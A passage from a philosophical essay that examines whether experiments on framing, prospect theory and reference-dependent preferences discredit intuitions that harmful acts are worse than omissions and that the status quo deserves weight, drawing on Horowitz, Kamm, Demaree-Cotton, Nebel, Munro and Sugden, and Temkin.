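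"Norm" can also mean a rule about what people should do. Societies have more rules against causing harm than rules requiring people to prevent it, and criminal law usually punishes omissions only in special circumstances, such as when a parent neglects a child. In Handfield and colleagues' first experiment, people who thought it much fairer to punish acts than omissions spent about 2.6 units more on punishing an act, while people who thought the two equally fair spent about 0.6 more. This supports an explanation based on rules, but participants rated fairness after they had punished, so some may have chosen ratings that justified how they had punished.

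People may do nothing because they expect to feel worse if an action goes wrong, but anticipated regret explains moral judgements less well. Jamison and colleagues expected participants to say that John and Ellen would regret a harmful action more than a harmful silence. Participants instead said that John and Ellen would regret the silence more, by 0.18 to 0.26 standard deviations. Participants may have thought that somebody willing to lie to the police is unlikely to feel sorry about it.

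## Whether the experiments discredit the intuitions

If people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions because of social norms or guesses about intention, their judgements may reveal more about psychology than about morality. Critics who reason in this way are making what philosophers call a debunking argument:

1. People judge two cases differently because the cases differ in their wording, in which outcome is the default, or in whether somebody acts.
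2. That difference is morally irrelevant.
3. A judgement that depends on a morally irrelevant difference is not evidence about what is right.
4. Therefore, people's intuitions about these cases are not evidence about what is right.

Experiments can show what people respond to, but calling it irrelevant is a moral claim. Nebel makes this point by comparing status quo bias with John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents. Rawls recognised that calling talents irrelevant was a substantive moral claim. Nebel also lists what critics of status quo bias usually dismiss, such as whether something already exists and whether a harm comes from an act or an omission. Each rival to the symmetry view rejects the second premise for one kind of difference.

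According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, some philosophers go further and deny that research on moral judgement has any relevance to ethics, on the grounds that no "ought" follows from a psychological "is". That seems too strong, since a psychological finding can support a moral conclusion when combined with a moral premise that everyone accepts. McDonald and colleagues point out that psychologists can show a way of judging to be unreliable to the extent that it responds to factors both sides agree are irrelevant.

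Wording that carries no information is such a factor, because all four positions treat it as irrelevant. Whether somebody acts is not such a factor, because people who judge acts more harshly than omissions in a study are judging as Foot and Quinn think they should.

A supporter of symmetry can still argue on other grounds that acting makes no moral difference. If that argument succeeds, the experiments help to explain why so many people believe otherwise, but they can't replace the argument.

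### Losses, gains and the rescue cases

Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, tried to explain away the intuitions without first arguing that acting is irrelevant. Quinn had relied on Foot's two rescue stories, in which rescuers may leave one person to die while they save five, but may not drive over a trapped man to reach the five. Horowitz thought that Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory could account for these reactions. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion).

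The trapped man is in no danger until the rescuers arrive, so readers take his survival as the reference point and see his death as a loss. The person in danger elsewhere will die without help, so readers take that death as the reference point and see a rescue as a gain. If a life gained counts for 1 and a life lost counts for 2, killing the trapped man instead of sparing him makes a difference of 2, while letting the other person die instead of saving them makes a difference of only 1. The reason not to kill therefore feels stronger than the reason to save. Horowitz concluded that people who share Quinn's reactions aren't responding to a moral difference between killing and letting die, and aren't making a moral judgement.

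However, these figures don't produce Quinn's verdict. If saving five people counts for 5 and killing one counts for −2, the rescuers should drive over the man. Prospect theory allows each additional life to count for less than the one before, but the five rescues together would have to count for less than 2 to make driving over him the worse choice. Horowitz was comparing how strong the reasons seem in two separate decisions, and acknowledged that prospect theory doesn't assume people evaluate different decisions on the same scale. The explanation therefore needs an assumption that the theory doesn't supply.

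Horowitz's comparison with the disease problem is also weak. Tversky and Kahneman changed their participants' reference point by rewording the options while the programmes stayed the same. Rewording can't turn driving over a man into failing to save him, because the rescuers do different things in the two stories. The disease experiment shows that a reference point can influence a verdict, but not that one explains the verdicts about the rescuers. Horowitz was more cautious about other thought experiments, saying that it is an empirical question how many of them have a similar explanation.

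Kamm (1998) replied to Horowitz's article in the next issue of *Ethics*. The reply, *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, examined whether Kahneman and Tversky's methods and results bear on moral philosophy. According to *Doing, allowing, gains, and losses*, Kamm's main objection is that losses and gains describe how people end up, while doing and allowing describe how an agent's conduct leads to that result. The two distinctions can divide cases differently, as these examples show.

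| | Somebody loses what they have | Somebody misses a gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | Driving over a healthy man | Tearing up a letter that offers a stranger a job |
| The agent does nothing | Letting a boulder roll onto a healthy man | Not offering the stranger a job |

If people cared only about losses and gains, they would judge the two cases in each column alike. Yet most people would presumably think it worse to drive over the man than to let the boulder hit him, although he loses his life either way. Horowitz could reply that people no longer take the man's survival as the reference point once the boulder is rolling. But then the reference point depends on whether the agent or something else threatens the man, which is very close to the distinction it was meant to replace.

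The story about the tennis player is a partial test, because Lendl's loss is the same whether John recommends the dressing or keeps quiet. People still judged the recommendation more harshly than the silence, though perhaps partly because it was deceitful.

Kamm has a different explanation of the disease problem. She distinguishes imposing a loss, failing to prevent a loss, and denying somebody a gain. In her view, the word "die" presents the programme as failing to prevent losses, while "saved" presents it as failing to provide gains. Failing to prevent a loss seems worse than denying a gain, but not as bad as imposing a loss.

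Kamm also claims that framing doesn't affect the distinction between doing and allowing if we apply it properly. On reflection, the disease kills the 400 people, so both programmes only allow deaths, however an experimenter describes them. Camilla Colombo, whose article summarises this exchange, isn't convinced. Kamm can say what applying the distinction properly means only because she already defines doing harm as intruding on what belongs to another person. If philosophers derive such definitions from their intuitions about cases, they can't use the definitions to show that the intuitions are sound.

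This objection matters because wording effects would be more damaging if they changed what people count as doing harm. Colombo suspects they do in the disease problem, but thinks they mostly affect unclear cases. People can disagree about whether choosing a vaccination programme causes the deaths of those it doesn't reach. But it is hard to imagine a description that would make readers think a man who holds a child's head under water is merely allowing the child to drown.

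In *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, another reply in *Ethics*, van Roojen (1999) argues that Horowitz misunderstands how people reflect on their immediate moral reactions. Many philosophers use reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles and judgements to each other in the light of relevant arguments (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). In this method, a reaction to the rescue stories is only a starting point. People also consider whether it makes sense to care about the difference between the stories, and they can drop the reaction if they conclude that it doesn't.

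Someone who learns about prospect theory might decide that it is silly to treat a surcharge differently from a lost discount, but still think that the trapped man has a stronger claim to be left alone than the other person has to be rescued. A psychological explanation of a judgement doesn't refute it, since there is presumably also a psychological explanation of why people believe that seven plus five is twelve.

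Reflection helps only if it is partly independent of the original reaction. Someone who checks an intuition about killing against ten similar intuitions may end up with a consistent set of judgements that all rest on a single error. But Quinn used cases and also argued from people's authority over their own bodies, so an opponent has to answer that argument as well as explain the reactions. A conservative about value could consistently accept much of Horowitz's psychological account because, as Nebel points out, Cohen's principle implies that losing an existing valuable thing really is worse than failing to gain an equally valuable one.

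### How often framing changes a verdict

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, asked people to resolve dilemmas in which one group or another would die. The outcomes were identical, but half the participants read about killing and half about saving, and the wording strongly influenced their answers. A trolley kills the person on the side track whichever word the experimenter uses, so even somebody who thinks killing is especially bad has no reason to change their answer.

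The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used such results to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument: intuitions subject to framing effects are unreliable, many moral intuitions are subject to them, and we ought to know this, so we aren't justified in trusting our intuitions in those circumstances unless something else supports them. Sinnott-Armstrong counts both the wording and the order in which people read stories as part of the frame.

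Demaree-Cotton replies that framing can influence a judgement without making it unreliable, because reliability depends on how likely the frame is to decide someone's answer. Suppose 90 per cent of people call an action right under one frame and 20 per cent under another. On her method, there is a 70 per cent chance that a random participant would have answered differently under the other frame, which would be a good reason to distrust the judgement. She applied the method to a range of published experiments on moral judgement. Where framing had a significant effect, an average of 80 per cent of participants would have given the same answer under either frame. The figure fell below 70 per cent for only four of the 30 significant results, and three of those came from one study with 25 participants in each group.

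Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief isn't justified if the believer should think it has a 45 per cent chance of being false. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 per cent reliability is probably enough to justify a belief, though further evidence could still overturn it. She adds that most of the experiments used strange dilemmas in which the right answer is hard to see. Outside ethics, framing has less influence when people feel strongly about a subject, so it may have less influence on ordinary moral beliefs.

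The 80 per cent figure is probably too optimistic, however. If half the people in each group approve of an action, the groups don't differ, but everybody might have answered differently under the other frame. The difference between two groups therefore gives only the minimum number of people whose answers would change. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that Demaree-Cotton treated this difference as the chance that a frame decides somebody's answer. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong avoided the problem by showing both frames to the same people. They tested four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthened the evidence against reliability.

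Several frames may also influence a judgement at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20 per cent chance of deciding somebody's answer, the chance that at least one did would be about 49 per cent. Demaree-Cotton raises this problem but says nobody had yet tested whether the effects combine this way.

A judgement that stays the same under every frame can still be wrong. If people have a mistaken preference for inaction, they may express it consistently however an experimenter words the question. Demaree-Cotton's count measures stability, so a high score can't show that the act/omission intuition is true. A low score would be evidence against it, but how low the score must be to discredit the intuition depends partly on what is at stake. As McDonald and colleagues say, we might tolerate an error rate in trivial matters that would be unacceptable where mistakes could break up families.

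Defenders of the symmetry view cannot easily appeal to framing-based scepticism, because arguments for their view also rely on intuitions about unusual stories. Rachels relied on readers' reactions to Smith and Jones, and Tooley relied on their reactions to the two brothers. If every intuition of this kind needs independent support, then so does the intuition that Jones is as bad as Smith.

### Whether philosophers do better

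Philosophers sometimes reply that such experiments show only that untrained people are unreliable. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this reply by giving moral stories in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. One pair of stories compared taking somebody's oxygen with not giving them oxygen, and another did the same with a vest. The table shows Demaree-Cotton's figures for the percentage of each group who judged the act and the omission equally good or bad.

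| Group | Oxygen: act first | Oxygen: omission first | Vest: act first | Vest: omission first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 21 | 37 | 44 | 33 |
| Academics outside philosophy | 18 | 34 | 42 | 23 |
| Philosophers | 17 | 29 | 38 | 25 |
| Philosophers with a PhD in ethics | 20 | 29 | 38 | 17 |

The order of the two stories made a difference of 9 to 21 percentage points, which was statistically significant everywhere except among the ethics specialists in the oxygen case. Philosophers were about as easily influenced as everyone else. Readers can't have learned more from one order than the other, since they had all read both stories by the end.

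The results are less damaging to the act/omission distinction itself. In every group and both orders, most people judged the act and the omission differently, although the order changed how many did so. Earlier experiments by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron were less reassuring. In one comparison, 66 per cent judged an act worse than an omission when they read about the omission first, but only 39 per cent did when they read about the act first.

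After the stories, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about general principles. Between 54 and 58 per cent of philosophers accepted the act/omission principle, that saving people by actively killing one person is worse than saving them by allowing one to die, and the order of the stories made no significant difference. Order did affect whether philosophers agreed that killing somebody as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect, with 62 per cent agreeing after one order and 46 per cent after the other.

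In a further study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. Philosophers were still as susceptible to order and wording as other academics. The delay didn't help, and neither did familiarity with the problems, a settled opinion about them or expertise on the issue. This is strong evidence against the idea that philosophical training protects people from these effects, at least in the short run.

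Later work is slightly more favourable to experts. Alex Wiegmann and Joachim Horvath compared expert ethicists with lay people on five well-known biases. The ethicists were vulnerable to some but had a small advantage on others. That advantage is too small to justify ignoring the problem, especially since nobody can tell in advance which intuitions benefit from it.

Researchers can also disagree about whether a frame is irrelevant. Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich used Bernard Williams's story about Jim, who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53 per cent said that Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19 per cent said that they themselves would be obliged to in his place. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9 per cent saying that Jim was obliged and 36 per cent that they would be. Sinnott-Armstrong counts the change from "Jim"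 to "you" as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. Until that dispute is settled, the answers don't show that either group is mistaken, though it is hard to see what knowledge would affect philosophers and other people in opposite ways.

### A rule of thumb or a principle

A stable intuition might still come from a rule of thumb that people apply where it doesn't belong. The rule that acts are worse than omissions is useful in ordinary life, where people who kill usually have worse motives than people who fail to help. But people who use it without thinking might also apply it to stories in which both people have the same motive.

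In a 2006 article, Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser studied whether people know which principles they follow by having them judge pairs of harmful choices and then justify any difference in their verdicts. Participants could generally cite the difference between acting and not acting, but generally not the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, although their judgements followed it. Ordinary people can therefore state the act/omission distinction and are willing to defend it, unlike some other patterns in their judgements.

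That doesn't show that the principle produced the judgements, since people may look for a principle afterwards. Cushman and Greene (2011) think this is what usually happens. People often judge in line with a philosophical or legal principle without being aware of it, and some of the patterns appear in early childhood, which suggests that we get our principles from our judgements. Cushman and Greene note that many philosophers work the same way, testing principles against cases and trying to systematise their intuitions.

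According to Joshua Greene's influential theory of moral judgement, when an agent can save several people by killing one, people's fast, effortless reactions tend to oppose the killing, while slow, effortful thought tends to favour saving more lives. In these dilemmas, opposing the killing always means doing nothing. If people refuse to intervene only because they haven't thought hard enough, making them think harder should change their answers, which experiments can test.

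A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 studies of this kind, with 14,003 participants. Some researchers made thinking harder by having people memorise strings of characters, go without sleep or answer quickly. Others told people to take their time or reason carefully. The average effect was in the direction Greene's theory predicts but was not statistically significant. It was also not significant for cases like the footbridge, where the theory predicts a particularly strong immediate reaction.

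These results give little evidence that people would abandon their reluctance to act if they thought more carefully. But they don't show that the reluctance comes from reasoning, because an immediate reaction can survive reflection. Many of the studies also didn't check whether their instructions or distractions had worked. And the dilemmas can't separate a dislike of acting from an objection to killing, since both lead to the same answer. A better test of the act/omission intuition would put people under time pressure while they judged an act and an omission with the same victim, motive and result.

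The speed of a judgement doesn't settle whether it is right. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe automatic judgements as fast and effortless and controlled ones as slow and effortful. They call controlled judgements "rational", but warn that they don't mean these lead to the best decision. A fluent speaker applies rules of grammar instantly and may be unable to state them, and a slow, careful argument can start from a false premise.

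The discovery that people follow a rule of thumb could even support normative inertia. Henning defends favouring the default as a rule that saves pointless deliberation, so he would expect sensible people to keep the default in a tie without thinking about it. His rule does not support the parents who refused a vaccine that was safer than the disease, because it permits any change for the better.

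## Whether preferences that depend on the status quo are coherent

Even if no debunking argument undermines a preference, it can still be faulty because it conflicts with the person's other preferences. Suppose someone with a mug would rather keep it than swap it for a chocolate bar, but would rather keep the chocolate if they had that instead. They seem to prefer the mug to the chocolate and also the chocolate to the mug. Nebel agrees that nobody can rationally have both preferences. Cohen's conservatism raises the same problem, because it can favour *David* over *Eve* when *David* exists and *Eve* over *David* when *Eve* exists.

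### One ordering for each starting point

In 1991, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people have a separate ordering of the options for each reference point, so that someone ranks a mug above chocolate when they have the mug and below it when they have the chocolate. Each ordering is consistent, and a person uses only one at a time.

Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, spell out the simplest version. Someone with reference point *r* values a bundle *x* of two goods at

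u(x, r) = v₁(x₁ − r₁) + v₂(x₂ − r₂),

where v₁ and v₂ convert a gain or loss of each good into a value, allowing for loss aversion. Suppose, with invented figures, that gaining either the mug or the chocolate counts for 4 and losing either counts for −6. Swapping the mug for the chocolate is then worth 4 − 6 = −2, and so is swapping the chocolate for the mug. The person keeps whichever they have.

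Giving people a separate preference ordering for each starting point removes the contradiction but doesn't show that the preferences are reasonable. We could also give people one ordering for programmes described in lives saved and another for programmes described in lives lost, and the majority's answers to the Asian disease problem would become consistent too. Tversky and Kahneman were describing how people choose, so anyone who wants to defend these choices still has to explain why a new starting point should change what a person prefers.

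The reference point is also unclear. Munro and Sugden imagine a man who buys a newspaper every morning and is now walking up to the news-stand. His reference point could be his usual morning, in which he has a newspaper, or his present position, in which he still has the money.

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that economists who let preferences change in this way treat one person with different possessions as several people, and so can't judge whether a decision makes the person better or worse off. If someone swaps the mug for the chocolate, the swap is a loss by the old ordering and a gain by the new one, and we have no way to choose between the two. People may also fail to predict how their preferences will shift once they own something. Munro and Sugden cite an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler that found some evidence of this.

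### Changing only for a large enough gain

Another approach is to keep a single scale of value and assume the agent is reluctant to switch. For example, option *x* might be worth 10, *y* 12 and *z* 14, with the agent switching only for a gain of more than 3.

| What the agent has | Offer | Gain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *y* | 2 | Refuses |
| *y* | *x* | −2 | Refuses |
| *y* | *z* | 2 | Refuses |
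| *x* | *z* | 4 | Accepts |

The agent keeps *x* when it has *x* and keeps *y* when it has *y*, which is status quo bias. It also refuses to move from *x* to *y* or from *y* to *z*, yet moves from *x* to *z*. These choices don't contradict each other, because a refusal here means only that the gain was too small. If it meant that the agent ranked the offer no higher than what it had, *z* would rank no higher than *x*, and accepting *z* would be a contradiction.

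The example is a simple case of the model in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013). In that model, a person has one scale of value, but what they already have limits which alternatives they find appealing, and they choose the best of those. The agent with *x* finds only *x* and *z* appealing.

Two agents with the same values and the same rule can end up in different places if they receive the same offers in a different order. This doesn't happen when they start from *x*. An agent there reaches *z* whether *y* or *z* comes up first, because it turns down *y* and waits, and it stays at *x* only if it can reach *z* only through *y*. But if an agent starts with something worth 8, the order matters. If *y* comes up first, the agent accepts it for a gain of 4, then refuses *z*, and ends with 12. If *z* comes up first, it ends with 14.

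Munro and Sugden call an option a "reflexive optimum" if it is the best option for someone who is already there. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all available, *y* and *z* are reflexive optima, but *x* isn't, because someone at *x* would move to *z*. Munro and Sugden prove that, in their model of trade, if there is only one reflexive optimum, someone who keeps taking worthwhile opportunities will approach it from any starting point. If there are several, the outcome depends on the person's history.

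### Money pumps

The standard argument that inconsistent preferences are irrational is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, this person should be willing to trade A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small sum to trade B for A. They end up with A again but with less money, even though they preferred what they got in each trade to what they gave up.

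Nobody can do this to the agent in the example, because every trade it accepts raises the value of what it has by more than 3 after any fee. After five trades it is more than 15 better off on its own scale, so it can't be back where it started, let alone poorer. The person with the mug is also safe, because a loop of two trades would mean swapping the mug for the chocolate and then the chocolate for the mug, and this person would refuse both.

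The agent loses the chance to improve. If it had to climb from 10 to 40 in ten steps of 3, it would refuse the first step and forgo a total gain of 30. In the same way, a government that accepted only large reforms could reject a long series of small ones that together would do a great deal of good.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the threshold of 3 represents. If each change really involves a loss of 3, moving directly from *x* to *z* brings a net gain of 1, but going through *y* means losing 6 to gain 4, so the agent is right to refuse that route. Cohen's conservatives could similarly object that going through *y* would destroy two valuable things instead of one. Bader's sequence of statues, with its bias of 3 towards whichever one exists, has the same structure. But if the threshold is only a reluctance to change, the agent gives up real gains for nothing.

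Reference-dependent preferences can be vulnerable to money pumps, because a person who values only gains and losses need not move up any fixed scale of value with each trade. Munro and Sugden show this with three bundles of two goods. Bundle *x* contains 1 unit of good 1 and 3 of good 2, *y* contains 2 of each, and *z* contains 3 of good 1 and 1 of good 2.

| Trade | Value of the change in good 1 | Value of the change in good 2 | Total |
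|---|---|---|---|
| *x* to *y* | 12 (gains 1) | −10 (loses 1) | 2 |
| *y* to *z* | 12 (gains 1) | −10 (loses 1) | 2 |
| *z* to *x* | −14 (loses 2) | 17 (gains 2) | 3 |

All three trades look attractive, and they lead back to *x*. If each carried a fee that counted for −1, the person would still accept them all and pay three fees on every circuit. These values satisfy loss aversion, since losing one unit of good 1 counts for −13 and gaining one for only 12. The cycle arises because losing two units counts for only −14, hardly worse than losing one. Tversky and Kahneman had assumed that each additional loss matters less than the one before, so one big loss can hurt less than several small ones.

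Munro and Sugden replace that assumption with a condition that rules out such loops. They argue that people who could be exploited in this way would probably learn to avoid it, and they knew of no evidence that people's choices form such loops. They also think that a strong enough status quo bias protects people from money pumps, because every step round a loop means giving up what one currently has.

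### Finer outcomes or missing preferences

Schick (1999), in *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value*, asks whether valuing things as gains or losses from the status quo conflicts with economics or with rationality. His model needs only one ordering because it distinguishes more outcomes. In Nebel's illustration, ending up with candy when you started with candy is a different outcome from ending up with candy when you started with a mug, so a single ordering can rank keeping what you have above swapping it, whichever you started with. This leaves open Broome's question of whether such a difference justifies a preference.

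Mandler proposes instead that people's preferences stay the same but are incomplete. For some pairs of options, a person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. An example is a person torn between two careers who stays torn when one salary rises slightly. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler denies that such gaps are irrational and argues that sticking to the status quo protects people who have them.

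Suppose someone torn between research and medicine has a research job. If they treated options they can't rank as interchangeable, they might swap it for a medical job, and later swap the medical job for the same research job at a lower salary. Each swap would seem acceptable, but they would end up doing the same work for less money. They can avoid this by leaving their current job only for something they prefer.

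The rule has a drawback like the one in the threshold example. Suppose someone has the research job at the lower salary and could get the higher salary only by taking the medical job first. They will refuse the medical job because they don't prefer it, and so will never get the higher salary. Someone who knows both offers are coming should take the medical job, so the rule makes most sense for people who can't predict their later options.

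As Nebel points out, this reason for favouring the status quo doesn't depend on anything being worth cherishing, because the rule's good effects justify it. It is closer to Henning's defence of leaving ties alone, and may be stronger in one respect, since avoiding losses is more important than saving effort. But it doesn't obviously help Henning's bystander, who has one switch to pull and no later trades to worry about.

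An experiment in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou, 2021) shows how hard it is to tell changing preferences from incomplete ones. Students chose between a safer lottery, worth £4.50 on average, and a riskier one with the same average and a larger top prize. Among students who started with no ticket, 34 per cent chose the riskier lottery. Another group held a ticket for the riskier lottery for two minutes before choosing, and 61 per cent kept it. But this group could also choose a third lottery, a worse version of the safer one. When students with no ticket had the same three options, 45 per cent chose the riskier lottery, so the fairer estimate of the effect of holding a ticket is about 16 percentage points. Ticket holders were also less likely to choose the safer lottery, but that difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

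Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou attribute the result to reference-dependent preferences. Of the ticket holders who gave a usable reason for their choice, 68 per cent mentioned the largest prize or said they liked risk, compared with 53 per cent of those who had the same options but no ticket. Only one holder mentioned convenience. Perhaps holding the ticket made people care more about the top prize. But people who couldn't rank the lotteries might also have kept their tickets, as Mandler would expect, and then cited the best thing about them.

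### Preferences that adapt to what is likely

Dorsey objects that preferences that depend on the status quo can be consistent and still be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has them. He starts from a familiar worry about people who have adapted to bad circumstances, such as Amartya Sen's "hopeless beggar" and "dominated housewife", who may come to want very little because they expect very little. If a woman comes to prefer being dominated, we shouldn't conclude that domination is good for her. Dorsey says that such preferences lack authority over a person's well-being, and he attributes this to status quo bias.

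Nebel offers a different explanation. The woman's preference is irrational because the nature of domination gives her strong reasons not to want it, and irrational preferences have no authority. This explanation doesn't depend on how she came to have the preference.

Dorsey's example of Erin, the failed dancer who trains herself to prefer painting, is harder to explain in this way, because a great painter's life isn't objectively worse than a great dancer's. Dorsey still denies that painting has become better for her. Erin prefers painting because it is the life she is likely to get, and under a principle he calls Independence, whether one thing would be better for a person than another doesn't depend on which is more likely to happen.

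Nebel thinks the principle is too strong, because it rules out reasons that everyone accepts. The cost to the United States of going metric, for example, depends on which units it already uses. Dorsey could answer that the cost of switching is part of the outcome. "Converting to metric" is then worse than "never converting" no matter how likely either is, which is consistent with Independence. Nebel allows that a narrower principle might avoid his objection, but he doubts that it would still rule out status quo bias.

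Nebel's other reply concerns alienation. He asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. As a basketball player, he would need far more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy than he has. If comparing the two lives requires setting aside his actual attitudes, it is hard to see why the answer should matter to him. Similarly, a disabled person may have relationships and projects that her disability has shaped, and she may reasonably think better of her disability than she would from a point of view alien to her.

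The reply creates a dilemma for Dorsey. If Independence excludes only facts about what is likely, Erin's present love of painting can still count, since it is a fact about her, and painting may be better for her after all. If Independence also excludes her present attitudes, she must judge her life as a stranger would. I think the alienation reply is the better of Nebel's two.

Martha Nussbaum suggested that a short child should be discouraged from hoping to become the world's best basketball player, to spare the child disappointment. Nebel agrees that changing a preference can do us good, but says this doesn't make the new preference correct, just as the comfort of a belief is no evidence that it is true. Nebel therefore doesn't defend Erin by saying that adapting makes her happier, but thinks that once she is a painter, conservatism gives her some reason to remain one. If she then learned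 that she could succeed as a dancer after all, going back would mean giving up her idea of herself as a painter. Nebel thinks this reason may be very weak, and her reasons to dance could outweigh it.

### If "better than" can go round in a circle

Most arguments about coherence assume that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Larry Temkin has given reasons to doubt this, and Nebel uses them to suggest a special role for the status quo.

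One of Temkin's arguments starts with a very long life that includes two years of excruciating torture. This life seems better than an equally long one with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of torture that is slightly milder again. After ten doublings the suffering lasts 2,048 years, and if the lives are long enough, the series can continue until the suffering is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. If "better than" is transitive, the life with the mosquito bites must be the worst in the series, yet it seems much better than the life with two years of torture.

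Temkin responds with the Essentially Comparative View, on which how good an outcome is depends on what we compare it with. Every option might then be worse than some other, leaving no best one to choose. Nebel suggests comparing each option with the status quo. In Temkin's example, a committee has to fill a vacancy, and every applicant would be better than nobody. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If A improves on the vacancy by 5, B by 4 and C by 3, the committee should appoint A, even though C is better than A when the two are compared directly.

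Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study a less demanding standard, under which a choice is rational if the chosen option is at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo. By that standard, the committee could appoint any of the three.

Nebel's proposal works only if the baseline stays fixed. Once the committee appoints A, A's having the job becomes the status quo. C is then an improvement on A, B on C, and A on B, so a committee that kept updating its baseline would cycle through the three candidates indefinitely unless the drawbacks of switching stopped it. To stay with A, it must keep comparing everyone with the original vacancy. But in experiments, people's reference points can shift within minutes.

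Temkin's view is also hard to accept because, as he now agrees, it is incompatible with saying that a world full of undeserved suffering is bad in itself. Nebel tries to make this easier to accept by suggesting that the suffering can still be bad in itself even if the world containing it can't be, and that when we call the world bad we may mean that it is worse than some point of comparison, such as a world in which nobody ever exists. Many people would rather reject one of the steps from torture to mosquito bites, in which case they wouldn't need a baseline. Nebel is unsure whether to give up transitivity, and offers the status quo baseline only as a proposal worth considering.
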